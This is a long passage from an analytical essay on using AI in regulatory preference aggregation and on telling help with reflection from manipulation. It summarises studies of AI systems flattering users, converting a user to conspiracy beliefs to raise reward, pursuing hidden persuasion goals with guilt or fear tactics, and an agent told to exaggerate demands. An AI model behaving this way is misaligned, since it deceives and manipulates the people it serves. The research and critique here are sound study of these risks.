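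Dworkin's filter would cause trouble for an environmental agency, because it removes kind preferences along with malicious ones. It would discard the external preference of someone in a distant city who would pay 20 dollars a year to protect the factory's neighbours. The *Regulatory tool* review suggests that Adler and Posner would probably give a resident's direct gain more weight than an outsider's moral concern, and that an environmentalist might do the reverse. Harsanyi's original filter would keep the outsider's preference if it came from sympathy, but officials would have to know people's motives, and few people admit to malice in a letter to an agency. Using an AI system to guess motives from the wording of comments would be a bad idea, because a citizen could lose her say over a guess she never sees. It is much safer for an agency to reject prejudice as a *reason* for a rule, whoever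 offers it.

Public discussion is an alternative to filtering. The political theorist Jon Elster (1986) contrasts a view of politics as adding up given preferences with one in which discussion can change them. Filtering alters the agency's data but leaves the prejudiced man's views unchanged. In a discussion, he has to give his reasons to the people he wants to harm, and he may reconsider.

### An AI agent for each group

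Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to use AI in these decisions. They don't want an agency to ask a single language model such as Claude or GPT what the rule should be. Such a model might give plausible reasons, but nobody could tell whether those reasons had produced its answer or whether it had made them up afterwards. Their system divides the work instead:

1. People whom the rule would affect enter their preferences on a website or phone app.
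2. A separate AI agent models the preferences of each stakeholder group, meaning people who share an interest in the decision, such as residents or plant owners.
3. The system combines the groups' preferences by an explicit aggregation rule that reflects the value the decision should serve, such as fairness.
4. It recommends a decision that fits the known facts and the law.
5. The regulator accepts the recommendation or rejects it. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that the law could require a regulator who rejects it to publish her reasons.

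The agency would publish the system and its rule so anyone could see how it had weighed the groups against one another. If scientists found that a pollutant was more dangerous than they had thought, the system could repeat the calculation and alert the regulator that an old decision was no longer justified. This would improve on a process that has to start almost from scratch.

Hofweber and colleagues say that no such system exists for regulation. Their proposal also lacks a step for refining preferences. They write that the recommendation would reflect each agent's "ideal rational decision", but the agents they describe only learn what each group wants. If the factory's neighbours underestimate the risk by half, their agent will accurately represent a 40-dollar preference that rests on a mistake. An agency could add a refinement step by giving people the facts, or a conversation with an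 AI reflector, before they enter anything in the app.

The system would also be only as easy to explain as its agents. Anyone can follow a published voting rule, but if a language model turned 5,000 comments into "what residents want", that step would remain largely unexplained. Someone also has to define the groups, which can overlap. A woman who works at the plant and has a child with asthma belongs to at least two.

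### Where to put the power plants

To show why the aggregation rule matters, Hofweber and colleagues imagine a government that can put several polluting power plants in one neighbourhood or spread them out. They give no numbers, so this example uses illustrative ones, with five districts of 1,000 residents each. If all the plants go in one district, each of its residents loses 12 units of well-being and nobody else loses any. If the plants are spread out, everyone loses 2.

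In a simple vote, the four districts that would get no plants outvote the fifth by 4,000 to 1,000, and the plants are all put there. The government could instead weight each vote by how much the voter personally stands to gain or lose. Each of the 4,000 would save 2 units if the plants were concentrated, for a total of 8,000. Each of the 1,000 would save 10 units if the plants were spread out, for a total of 10,000, so the weighted vote favors spreading them out.

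Suppose the government keeps the simple vote but first gives people time to think and a chance to hear from those who would live beside the plants. If 1,600 of the 4,000 decide they would rather take a share of the pollution, spreading it wins by 2,600 votes to 2,400.

| | Before reflection | After 1,600 people change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Concentrate, 4,000 to 1,000 | Spread, 2,600 to 2,400 |
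| Votes weighted by personal stake | Spread, 10,000 to 8,000 | Spread, 13,200 to 4,800 |

Refining preferences can therefore change the outcome on its own, and so can changing the aggregation rule. Reflection may also leave the result unchanged. If only 1,400 people had changed their minds, concentration would still have won a simple vote by 2,600 to 2,400.

Hofweber and colleagues say that weighting by harm favours fairness, but it does so here only because spreading the plants also does less total harm (10,000 units, compared with 12,000). If living beside all the plants harmed each person by 9 units instead of 12, the weighted vote would favour concentrating them, 8,000 to 7,000. One district would then suffer all the harm under a rule that was supposed to protect it. A rule that minimised the loss of the worst-off person would still spread the plants, since that person would lose 2 units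 instead of 9. So a government that wants "fairness" has to specify which kind before anyone can write the software.

Weighted votes also reward exaggeration. If each of the 4,000 claims that they would lose 3 units instead of 2 from spreading the plants, they win by 12,000 to 10,000. AI representatives could make exaggeration routine. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes an experimental instruction for an agent to overstate what its user wants. If the user wants a priority to get 60 percent and the group's policy gives it 40, the instruction is to ask for 100. An agency could reduce the problem by estimating people's stakes from measurements of pollution and health instead of asking them.

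Filtering and reflection can also work against each other. The 1,600 people changed their minds because of what would happen to others, so their new preference is external in Dworkin's sense. An agency that counted only personal preferences would count them on their original side. I doubt many people would call that an improvement, which is another reason to prefer a filter that removes only malicious preferences.

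Even perfect reflection would not remove the need for a rule for aggregating preferences. In later work, Adler applied social choice theory, the study of such rules, to the preferences of idealised advisors. Two fully informed advisors can still disagree because the people they advise have different interests. The theory's impossibility results show that no rule can meet certain sets of reasonable conditions at once, and they still hold when everyone is better informed.

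### Predicting objections and showing disagreement

Asking thousands of people what they want is expensive, so an agency might use a model to predict it. In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish between using such predictions as part of the decision procedure, much like votes, and using them only to inform policymakers. They describe how officials could use predictions to screen a policy for likely objections, to check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and to justify a proposal.

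Screening seems the most useful of these. A model might predict that residents of one of the five districts, which already has a waste incinerator, will object strongly to anything more. Government officials can then ask them, and if the prediction was wrong, the officials have lost only an afternoon. Justification is much riskier, because an official who says "the model predicts that 60 percent would approve" can make it sound as if 60 percent *have* approved. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, argue that officials should treat simulated opinions as a starting point, not as public opinion.

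What the model predicts also matters. Lim and Savulescu separate predictions of people's preferences from inferences about their values. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) separates models that act as delegates, doing what people say they want, from models that act as trustees for their long-term interests. A delegate might predict that the factory's neighbours would pay 40 dollars for the filter, while a trustee might recommend the filter anyway. Officials who are told only that "residents would support this" can't tell which kind of model produced the conclusion.

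Another system is meant to show officials why people disagree. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a set of AI agents that debate a policy, each with its own demographic background and ethical outlook. A language model proposes the agents, or the user chooses them. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes it. The system then reports how each surviving proposal fares under several standards, including different philosophical traditions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the agents can't agree, it reports and explains the disagreement as a result in itself, instead of forcing a majority view.

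This would suit the power plants case well. A report that the districts disagree because one side cares about total harm and the other about the worst-off person would help an official more than a recommendation to spread the plants. But KITA's agents are a language model's simulations of the people concerned. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population, and warn that a viewpoint missing from the original set of agents can't be recovered later. They also describe ways to test the system on past policy debates, including altered versions to detect when the model is merely reproducing what happened from its training data. They give no scores from those tests, so it is hard to say how often the agents find the objections that real people raised.

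### Keeping values out of the forecast

People's preferences may change after reflection, so an agency needs systems it can adjust. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways to build a model that helps with decisions. Developers can build priorities into training, for instance by penalising some errors more than others. Or they can train the model only to estimate probabilities and let the user apply her priorities afterwards.

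Suppose a regulator must decide which chemicals to restrict. Restricting a safe one costs *c*<sub>FP</sub> (a false positive) and allowing a harmful one costs *c*<sub>FN</sub> (a false negative). She should restrict a chemical if its probability of being harmful is at least

*τ* = *c*<sub>FP</sub> / (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>)

If allowing a harmful chemical is 9 times as bad as restricting a safe one, *τ* is 10 percent, and a regulator should restrict any chemical whose chance of being harmful is higher than that. If two equally common types of chemical have a 15 percent and a 45 percent chance of being harmful, she should restrict both. Training a model for exactly these priorities therefore gives it little reward for telling the two types apart, and in the extreme case it might give every chemical the same score, equivalent to a 30 percent chance of harm.

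Later, after a public debate, the government decides that allowing a harmful chemical is only 3 times as bad. The threshold rises to 25 percent, so the regulator should now allow the first type. She can't do this with the merged scores, because she can no longer tell which chemicals are of that type.

| Cost of allowing a harmful chemical | Average cost if the model separates the types | Average cost if it merges them |
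|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The merged model performed just as well until people changed their minds. Gans proves a general version of this result for yes-or-no outcomes. Under his assumptions, a model trained without preferences does at least as well on average, whatever the user's priorities are. The main assumption is that building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions. He notes that this assumption has to be checked because it can fail with some common ways of weighting errors.

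Gans's theorem assumes that the regulator uses the probabilities correctly, and working out thresholds takes effort. If overworked officials would misuse a detailed forecast, a model with the priorities already built in may lead to better decisions. The theorem also concerns predictions of facts, such as whether a chemical is harmful, so it doesn't show how to build Hofweber's agents, which predict preferences.

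Whichever design an agency uses, it has to write down its priorities. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq see this as an opportunity, because an agency that has to put a number on each kind of error must be explicit about its goals and can show the public how it made the trade-off. But they warn that people make these judgements earlier, at the design stage, where the public may not see them. People are likely to argue over a ratio of 9 to 1 in a published rule, but probably won't if it's in an engineer's code.

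### What agencies use AI for

In late 2026 governments mostly use AI in this area to sort what people have already said. The British government's tool, Consult, analyses written answers to public consultations. According to *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a language model classifies each answer by whether it agrees with the proposal. It then lists themes, rewords them neutrally and matches each answer to them. On a question about advertising unhealthy food, for example, the themes might include "freedom of choice". Civil servants can edit the results, and the tool makes no policy decisions.

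The department compared an early version of Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with two policy advisers, using a senior colleague's answers as the standard. The tool matched her themes 62 percent of the time, while the advisers matched them 70 to 73 percent of the time. The advisers agreed with each other only 62 percent of the time, so the task is partly a matter of judgement. Consult took 3 minutes to do work that took people 6 hours. Newer models probably do better.

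Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* page. Demand already exceeds capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) page directs interested teams to a waiting list. The housing ministry (MHCLG) is also piloting AI for local planning consultations. Its *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot that groups and summarises responses so that planning officers can spend more time on judgement.

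American agencies also use AI to analyse public comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify commenters by whether they support, oppose or are neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments. The EPA has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on certain rules, according to E&E News' *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*.

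Some agencies go further and use AI to write the regulations themselves, according to the legal scholar Bridget Dooling in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She says agencies don't disclose which rules they wrote with AI, so someone who wants to challenge a rule on those grounds can't tell which rules those are. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but insists that "policy decisions are human terrain".

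Sorting comments records stated preferences more quickly, which is worth doing, but it doesn't improve them. Consult doesn't point out when a respondent has misread the proposal or prompt her to consider the cost. It also can't capture the views of people who never wrote in. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that better analysis doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative. It also describes a Dutch product, Dembrane, that comes closer to refinement. Dembrane records small-group conversations and analyses them while the participants are still in the room, so that they can correct and discuss the analysis.

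Hofweber's proposal relies on the regulator having time to disagree with the system, which may be too much to expect. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that view from an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written justification and accepting it requires only a signature, a short-staffed office will mostly accept. Requiring brief reasons for both would remove that imbalance.

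More staff would not solve everything, though. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. An agency that had already decided to concentrate the plants could run the siting model under several aggregation rules and publish the result that supported its decision, unless it had to announce the rule in advance.

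### Whose preferences an agency should refine

Officials have good reason to start by refining their own preferences. Sunstein, in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defends cost-benefit analysis mainly as a way to correct predictable errors of thought. People react strongly to vivid dangers, see the benefits of a rule but not its costs, and judge each case in isolation. An AI assistant could help correct these errors. If an official supports one rule that costs 2 million dollars for each life it saves and rejects another that costs 1 million, the assistant can ask her what justifies the difference. She may have a good answer, which she will eventually have to give in public.

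Unlike the insurance buyer, the regulatory official has no authority to revise the goals her decision serves. If Congress has told the agency to protect public health and she concludes after much thought that economic growth matters more, she has learned about her own preferences but still can't loosen the regulatory limit on that basis.

Refining the public's preferences is harder to justify, since an agency that has drafted a rule usually wants people to like it. The case for leaving those preferences alone is strongest when a choice affects only the person making it and she knows the relevant facts. But the factory's neighbours misjudge the risk, and their answers help decide what everyone nearby breathes. Correcting the risk figure is reasonable, but the agency shouldn't assume that people would pay twice as much for twice the benefit. It can tell a random sample of residents the true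 risk and ask them again, or commission a deliberative poll if the rule is important enough. It should publish the totals from before and after the correction, so that residents can see how much of the case for the filter depends on it.

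## Telling help with reflection from manipulation

An agency that wants the factory's neighbours to value the filter more highly could tell them the true risk from the smoke or show them photographs of children in hospital. Either might raise the average offer from 40 dollars to 80, and the published totals would look the same. To know whether the agency helped people reflect or manipulated them, we have to know how it changed their minds.

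### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between persuading people with reasons and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews attempts to define it more precisely. On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal adverts would if they worked. But guilt trips and peer pressure don't bypass reasoning, since the victim usually thinks about them a good deal. If we widen the definition to cover every influence that isn't a reason, dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking also count as manipulation.

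On a second account, manipulators exploit weaknesses. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Robert Noggle later proposed, more exactly, that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. By these standards, a belief should be true, fear should fit the danger, and attention should go to what matters for the choice.

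In the third account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. That describes the main danger of an assistant that knows its user's habits. But as a general definition of manipulation, it leaves out a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, because he doesn't hide his method or his aim.

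Suppose a developer sincerely believes that plan B is best for the insurance buyer and instructs an assistant to persuade her. The assistant shows her the correct sums but doesn't tell her that plan B excludes her doctor. Everything it tells her is true and she reasons well about it, so nothing is wrong under the first account. The persuasion is wrong under the secrecy account, because she doesn't know that someone selected the facts to lead her to a particular answer.

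Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". The persuader believes the conclusion but withholds a fact that the listener might take as a reason against it. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission. A car buyer knows that a salesman will leave things out and can ask someone else, but most people expect an assistant to mention whatever matters. Breakey allows a persuader who is short of time to concentrate on the strongest points. His "sunlight test" asks whether the method could still work with the listener's understanding and consent. An assistant fails this test if it doesn't mention the user's doctor so that the user will choose plan B.

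Now suppose the assistant asks, "What would happen to your children if you fell ill and couldn't pay?" She can see the question and has to think to answer it. If she has no savings and a 6,000-dollar deductible, her fear fits the danger, and the question has helped her notice that danger. If she has 50,000 dollars in the bank, the same question creates a fear that doesn't fit. Noggle's standard explains the difference best. Asking a competent person whether she can really trust herself with money is also manipulative by that standard. The encyclopedia's examples of manipulation include making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on advice. This is especially harmful because it weakens her ability to check anything else she hears.

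A warm tone is the hardest case to classify. Warmth is no reason to choose a plan, but if any use of it counted as manipulation, every kind doctor would be manipulative. It seems harmless when it gets someone to listen to a fact, and objectionable when they accept a plan because they would feel rude refusing. A developer could compare how often people accept the same advice in a warm and a neutral tone. A large gap would be a warning sign but not proof of manipulation, since people also ignore good advice that sounds cold.

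Most of these definitions assume that the manipulator intends something, but a developer may not have intended any of the tactics its system learned. Michael Klenk's account fits this situation better. He argues that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person. A company would do this if it trained an assistant to get users to agree and never checked why they agreed.

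### Why later approval cannot decide

We can't tell help from manipulation just by asking the person afterwards whether she approves of how the conversation changed her, so we still need the definitions. An example shows why. A woman rates option A at 6 and option B at 4, and she could have either of two conversations before choosing.

| | Option A | Option B | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 6 | 4 | A |
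| After the first dialogue | 8 | 3 | A |
| After the second dialogue | 2 | 9 | B |

After the first dialogue, she thinks the second would have led her to an option worth 3 instead of 8. After the second, she thinks the first would have led her to one worth 2 instead of 9. Either way, she is glad she had the dialogue she did and would regard the other as a mistake. Both dialogues therefore pass the test, which gives no way to choose between them.

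Comparing the 9 with the 8 doesn't help, because she gave the two ratings in different states of mind. A system that aimed for the highest later rating would pick whichever conversation left her most enthusiastic. We also can't tell from the table which dialogue was honest. The second may have told her that option A excludes the treatment she needs, or it may have frightened her with a story about someone else.

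Even when everyone agrees that the result is good, approval may not excuse the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. She might well thank him later, and he may have been right to do it, but an honest way to help would still have been better. Disapproval is an equally unreliable test for manipulation, because someone who has just learned an unwelcome truth may wish she had never asked.

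Approval still has some value as evidence. If people regret a conversation even after it has changed them, something has probably gone wrong. But checking for regret is much better at catching failed manipulation than successful manipulation.

### Systems that can change what they are meant to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how training can favour manipulation even if nobody wants it. In a standard model of machine learning, a system takes an action *a*, the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the step. The paper adds a variable *θ* for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world.

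The paper's example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up his reactions as they happen, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so its best policy is to convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

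Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which ratings a system should maximise:

| Ratings to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | It has even more freedom to convert him, because his earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can hold people to wants they have outgrown |
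| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| The person's at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Doing nothing may be the only policy allowed |
| The person's at the next step only | It can still use clickbait, which pays off at once |
| One set that the designer treats as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
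| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy allowed |

The second row of the table is later approval. Carroll and colleagues think training language models on people's ratings resembles it, because a model can raise its score by answering better, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information.

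Relying on a person's initial preferences can also cause problems. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him to become one, and he will then hate it. The system will still keep him in that life because he rated it highly at the start.

If we judge the two dialogues by the option the woman ends up with, the rule in the last row does badly, even though it sounds safest. She chooses A both with no conversation and after the first dialogue, so no version of her can rate the first dialogue's outcome as worse than doing nothing. The second dialogue leads to B, which is 2 points worse than A by her original ratings and 5 points worse by those she would have after the first dialogue. The rule therefore forbids the second dialogue, even if it would have corrected a serious mistake about A.

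Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence most people would welcome. For example, Bob's numbers would also fit a man who hates his first piano lesson and loves every later one. The model shows when a system has an incentive to change someone, but a person still has to judge whether the change is good.

A system trained only to predict preferences can have a similar incentive. Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* that you can make a prediction more accurate by improving it or by changing the world to fit it. He imagines a doctor whose model predicts that a patient will prefer radiation to surgery. The patient prefers surgery, so the doctor shows him gruesome pictures of surgical accidents to protect the model's accuracy score. No decent doctor would do this, but ordinary training rewards accuracy however the model achieves it. The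 film recommenders that change their viewers' tastes are an everyday example.

Sharadin concludes that nobody should test patient preference predictors on patients until developers can show that their models have no incentive to shape preferences, and he knew of no way to show this. That requirement is too strict for the predictors' original use. A patient in a persistent vegetative state can't read a prediction, so the prediction can't change what she wants, and a model that learns only from old records gets no reward for influencing anyone. His argument is stronger against an assistant that tells a conscious user what she would prefer, records what she does and learns from the result. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI repeatedly predicted which of two options participants would choose. Some participants said the prediction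 had no effect on them, but people often can't tell what influenced them, so developers should check what people choose instead of relying on what they report.

### Limits on influence

If no single set of ratings can serve as the standard, a developer can limit how a system changes people. Kanwal and Tran propose five such limits in *Constructive Alignment*:

- *Inner coherence*: the system should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
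- *Reflective endorsement*: she should not, looking back, strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

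They write the third limit as a budget. If Δ<sub>t</sub> is the distance at time *t* between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline, then

Σ Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ *B* and every Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub>

*B* caps the total influence and *δ*<sub>max</sub> caps the influence at any one time. In the example, we could measure distance by adding up the changes in the two ratings. The first dialogue moves them by 2 + 1 = 3 points and the second by 4 + 5 = 9. The first fits within a budget of 5 and the second exceeds it, again regardless of which one was honest.

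The other limits also allow some manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. Her wants no longer conflict and she approves of the result, which meets the first two limits. The one-sided briefing about plan B meets the epistemic integrity limit because it improves the buyer's beliefs about cost without changing her beliefs about her doctor. Only the influence budget is likely to rule out what Alice's assistant does, and only if someone sets it low enough.

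Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the baseline and the measures of distance open, and say that each choice involves a judgement about values. A baseline of no intervention makes sense for a shopping assistant but not for a school or an addiction service, whose purpose is to change people. They also suggest stricter limits for systems with more influence, so a simple price-comparison tool wouldn't have to model its users' values.

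One simpler repair people have suggested is to require approval from both the earlier and the later self. In the example, this rule accepts the first dialogue, since she preferred A before and after it, and rejects the second. But flattery can pass this test too, because it leaves people more attached to what they already wanted. When applied to outcomes, the rule favours conversations that confirm a first opinion over those that correct it.

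Asking beforehand for consent to a *method* works better. The woman can say that she wants to hear every cost and the best case for each option, but no appeals to her fear of debt. She can then change her mind completely without anyone breaking the agreement. Consent given in advance can still conflict with what someone wants later. In another version of Alice's case, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, then asks for some. A delay she agreed to in advance would respect both requests better than refusal or immediate obedience, provided she can cancel the arrangement.

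Disclosure makes consent meaningful when it is specific. A general warning that "this assistant may try to influence you" is almost no use to a user. If she reads "The maker of plan B pays us when you choose it", she knows what to discount, and if she also gets a summary of the facts the assistant left out, she can consider them herself. Disclosure doesn't remove every influence, because a frightening picture can still frighten someone who knows why she is looking at it.

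The last safeguard is to keep the choice reversible, so that a bad conversation does less damage. A buyer can think for a week before she signs, talk to someone else and change plans the following year. This doesn't help with irreversible choices such as having a child, and it protects people only if they notice a reason to reconsider. Prior consent to a method, specific disclosure and time to reconsider seem more useful than any test of approval, because they leave the person able to find out how the conversation influenced her.

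### What happens when people talk to AI

Many people worry about *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. If someone leans towards an option and a chatbot keeps supplying reasons for it, she might become more extreme in her opinion. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans across 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support an economic policy.

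Each participant faced ten of the decisions. For each one, she first said which way she was leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then randomly assigned her to no conversation, a chat with a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or a chat with a version instructed to make her feel confident in her leaning. Then she made her choice. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and used GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

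| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its points that supported the user's first leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on the gap compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the chats would instead push people further apart.

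The likely explanation is that the chatbots also supplied useful information and that users allowed for some flattery. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and a larger share of opposing points. The balance of arguments predicted the result better than the amount of flattery did, which suggests that what an assistant leaves out matters more than a friendly tone. If users correct for the sycophancy they expect, an unannounced increase would be more dangerous than a level they are used to.

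These results are reassuring about one danger, but a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better reflection. Many of the decisions had no correct answer, and a chatbot that nudged everybody towards the same option would also narrow the gap. The effect didn't depend on how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, so more time to think doesn't seem to explain it, although questions did prompt some people to change their ratings in Li and colleagues' trial. The chats were also short and mostly concerned unfamiliar problems. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who talked to a deliberately sycophantic AI about a personal quarrel were less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to one designed not to be sycophantic.

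AI can also influence people by disagreeing with them. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This looks like a good example of help, since the model mostly argued from facts that people could check.

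In 2026 Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants rated the version that promoted the conspiracy more favourably, so a user survey would have picked the wrong system. A second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and an instruction to use only accurate information greatly reduced the model's ability to create them. However, that instruction wouldn't stop someone from misleading people with carefully selected truths.

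The largest study here, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure manipulation itself in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to move them in one direction. For half of these people, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt, fear or false urgency. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then recorded how people's opinions changed and whether they would act, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on the investment.

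In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. For investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views, but it was no better at reversing views or getting people to stake money. For supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards did, while the version with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

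More manipulative tactics didn't reliably produce more persuasion, so a safety test that counts only changed minds could miss them. A test that looks only for threats and guilt could miss a hidden goal. Even without instructions to manipulate, Gemini was pursuing a goal that participants didn't know about, which is already a problem on the secrecy account. Another language model counted the tactics, and the funds and supplements were fictitious, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

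Akbulut and colleagues also review other recent trials. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual content affected persuasion more than model size or personalisation did. By contrast, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages worked considerably better when matched to someone's psychological profile. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI can persuade better than people with a financial incentive to win, as did Schoenegger and colleagues (2026). Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland mainly by presenting facts and evidence. If AI persuades mainly through facts, the one-sided briefing Breakey describes may be a more realistic danger than charm.

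### Whether AI is worse than the alternatives

A defender of AI advice can reply, as Sunstein does about nudges, that people never decide free of influence. If the insurance buyer doesn't ask an assistant, she will still hear from advertisers, friends and her social media feed. This is a good reason to compare AI with what people would otherwise use. Conlon and Schwardmann's no-chat group provides one such comparison. The slanted cards in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments provide another, since they resemble a partisan leaflet.

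The fact that some influence is unavoidable is a poor excuse for deliberate steering, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded subway who can't avoid bumping into people, but who still isn't entitled to shove a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to list the plans in some order, but that doesn't entitle its owner to put the most profitable one first.

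People can also defend themselves against some of the alternatives better than others. A buyer discounts an advert because she knows who paid for it. She knows many of her friends' prejudices, and a friend who gives her bad advice may face her complaints long afterwards. A feed is more like an AI assistant, because it learns from her reactions and she can't see what it shows to others. Being no worse than her feed is a low standard for an assistant she consults as an adviser.

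Scale makes small biases matter more. Suppose one slanted question from an AI moves 2 in every 100 buyers towards plan B. Among 10 million buyers, that is 200,000 people, all moved in the same direction. If each buyer had asked a friend instead, the friends would be biased too, but many of their biases would cancel out. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. An AI's developer could easily find a shift of 2 in 100 by comparing groups of users.

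Whether developers will check for manipulation depends partly on what is profitable. The evidence on flattery is mildly encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model favoured the user's leaning on average, but the tendency had not grown since 2024. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, so companies may gain little by adding more flattery.

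Customers can notice flattery and punish it, but they can't easily punish an assistant for leaving out a plan they never heard about, and a company that earns commission has a reason to leave it out. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with methods for measuring and detecting manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities. An auditor could also run the same customers' questions through an assistant with and without its commercial instructions, then compare which plans it recommends and which facts it omits. The auditor would need access to those instructions, which a company with something to hide is unlikely to share.

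## Whose reflection counts

A government could pass every check for manipulation and still bias the outcome. Suppose that before deciding where to put the power plants, it offers everyone in the five districts an evening with an honest AI reflector. It has to decide how to reach people who can't spare an evening and what the reflector will treat as a good reason. It also has to decide how much the views of people who stayed away will count, and who will speak for infants, animals and people not yet born.

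### Who takes part

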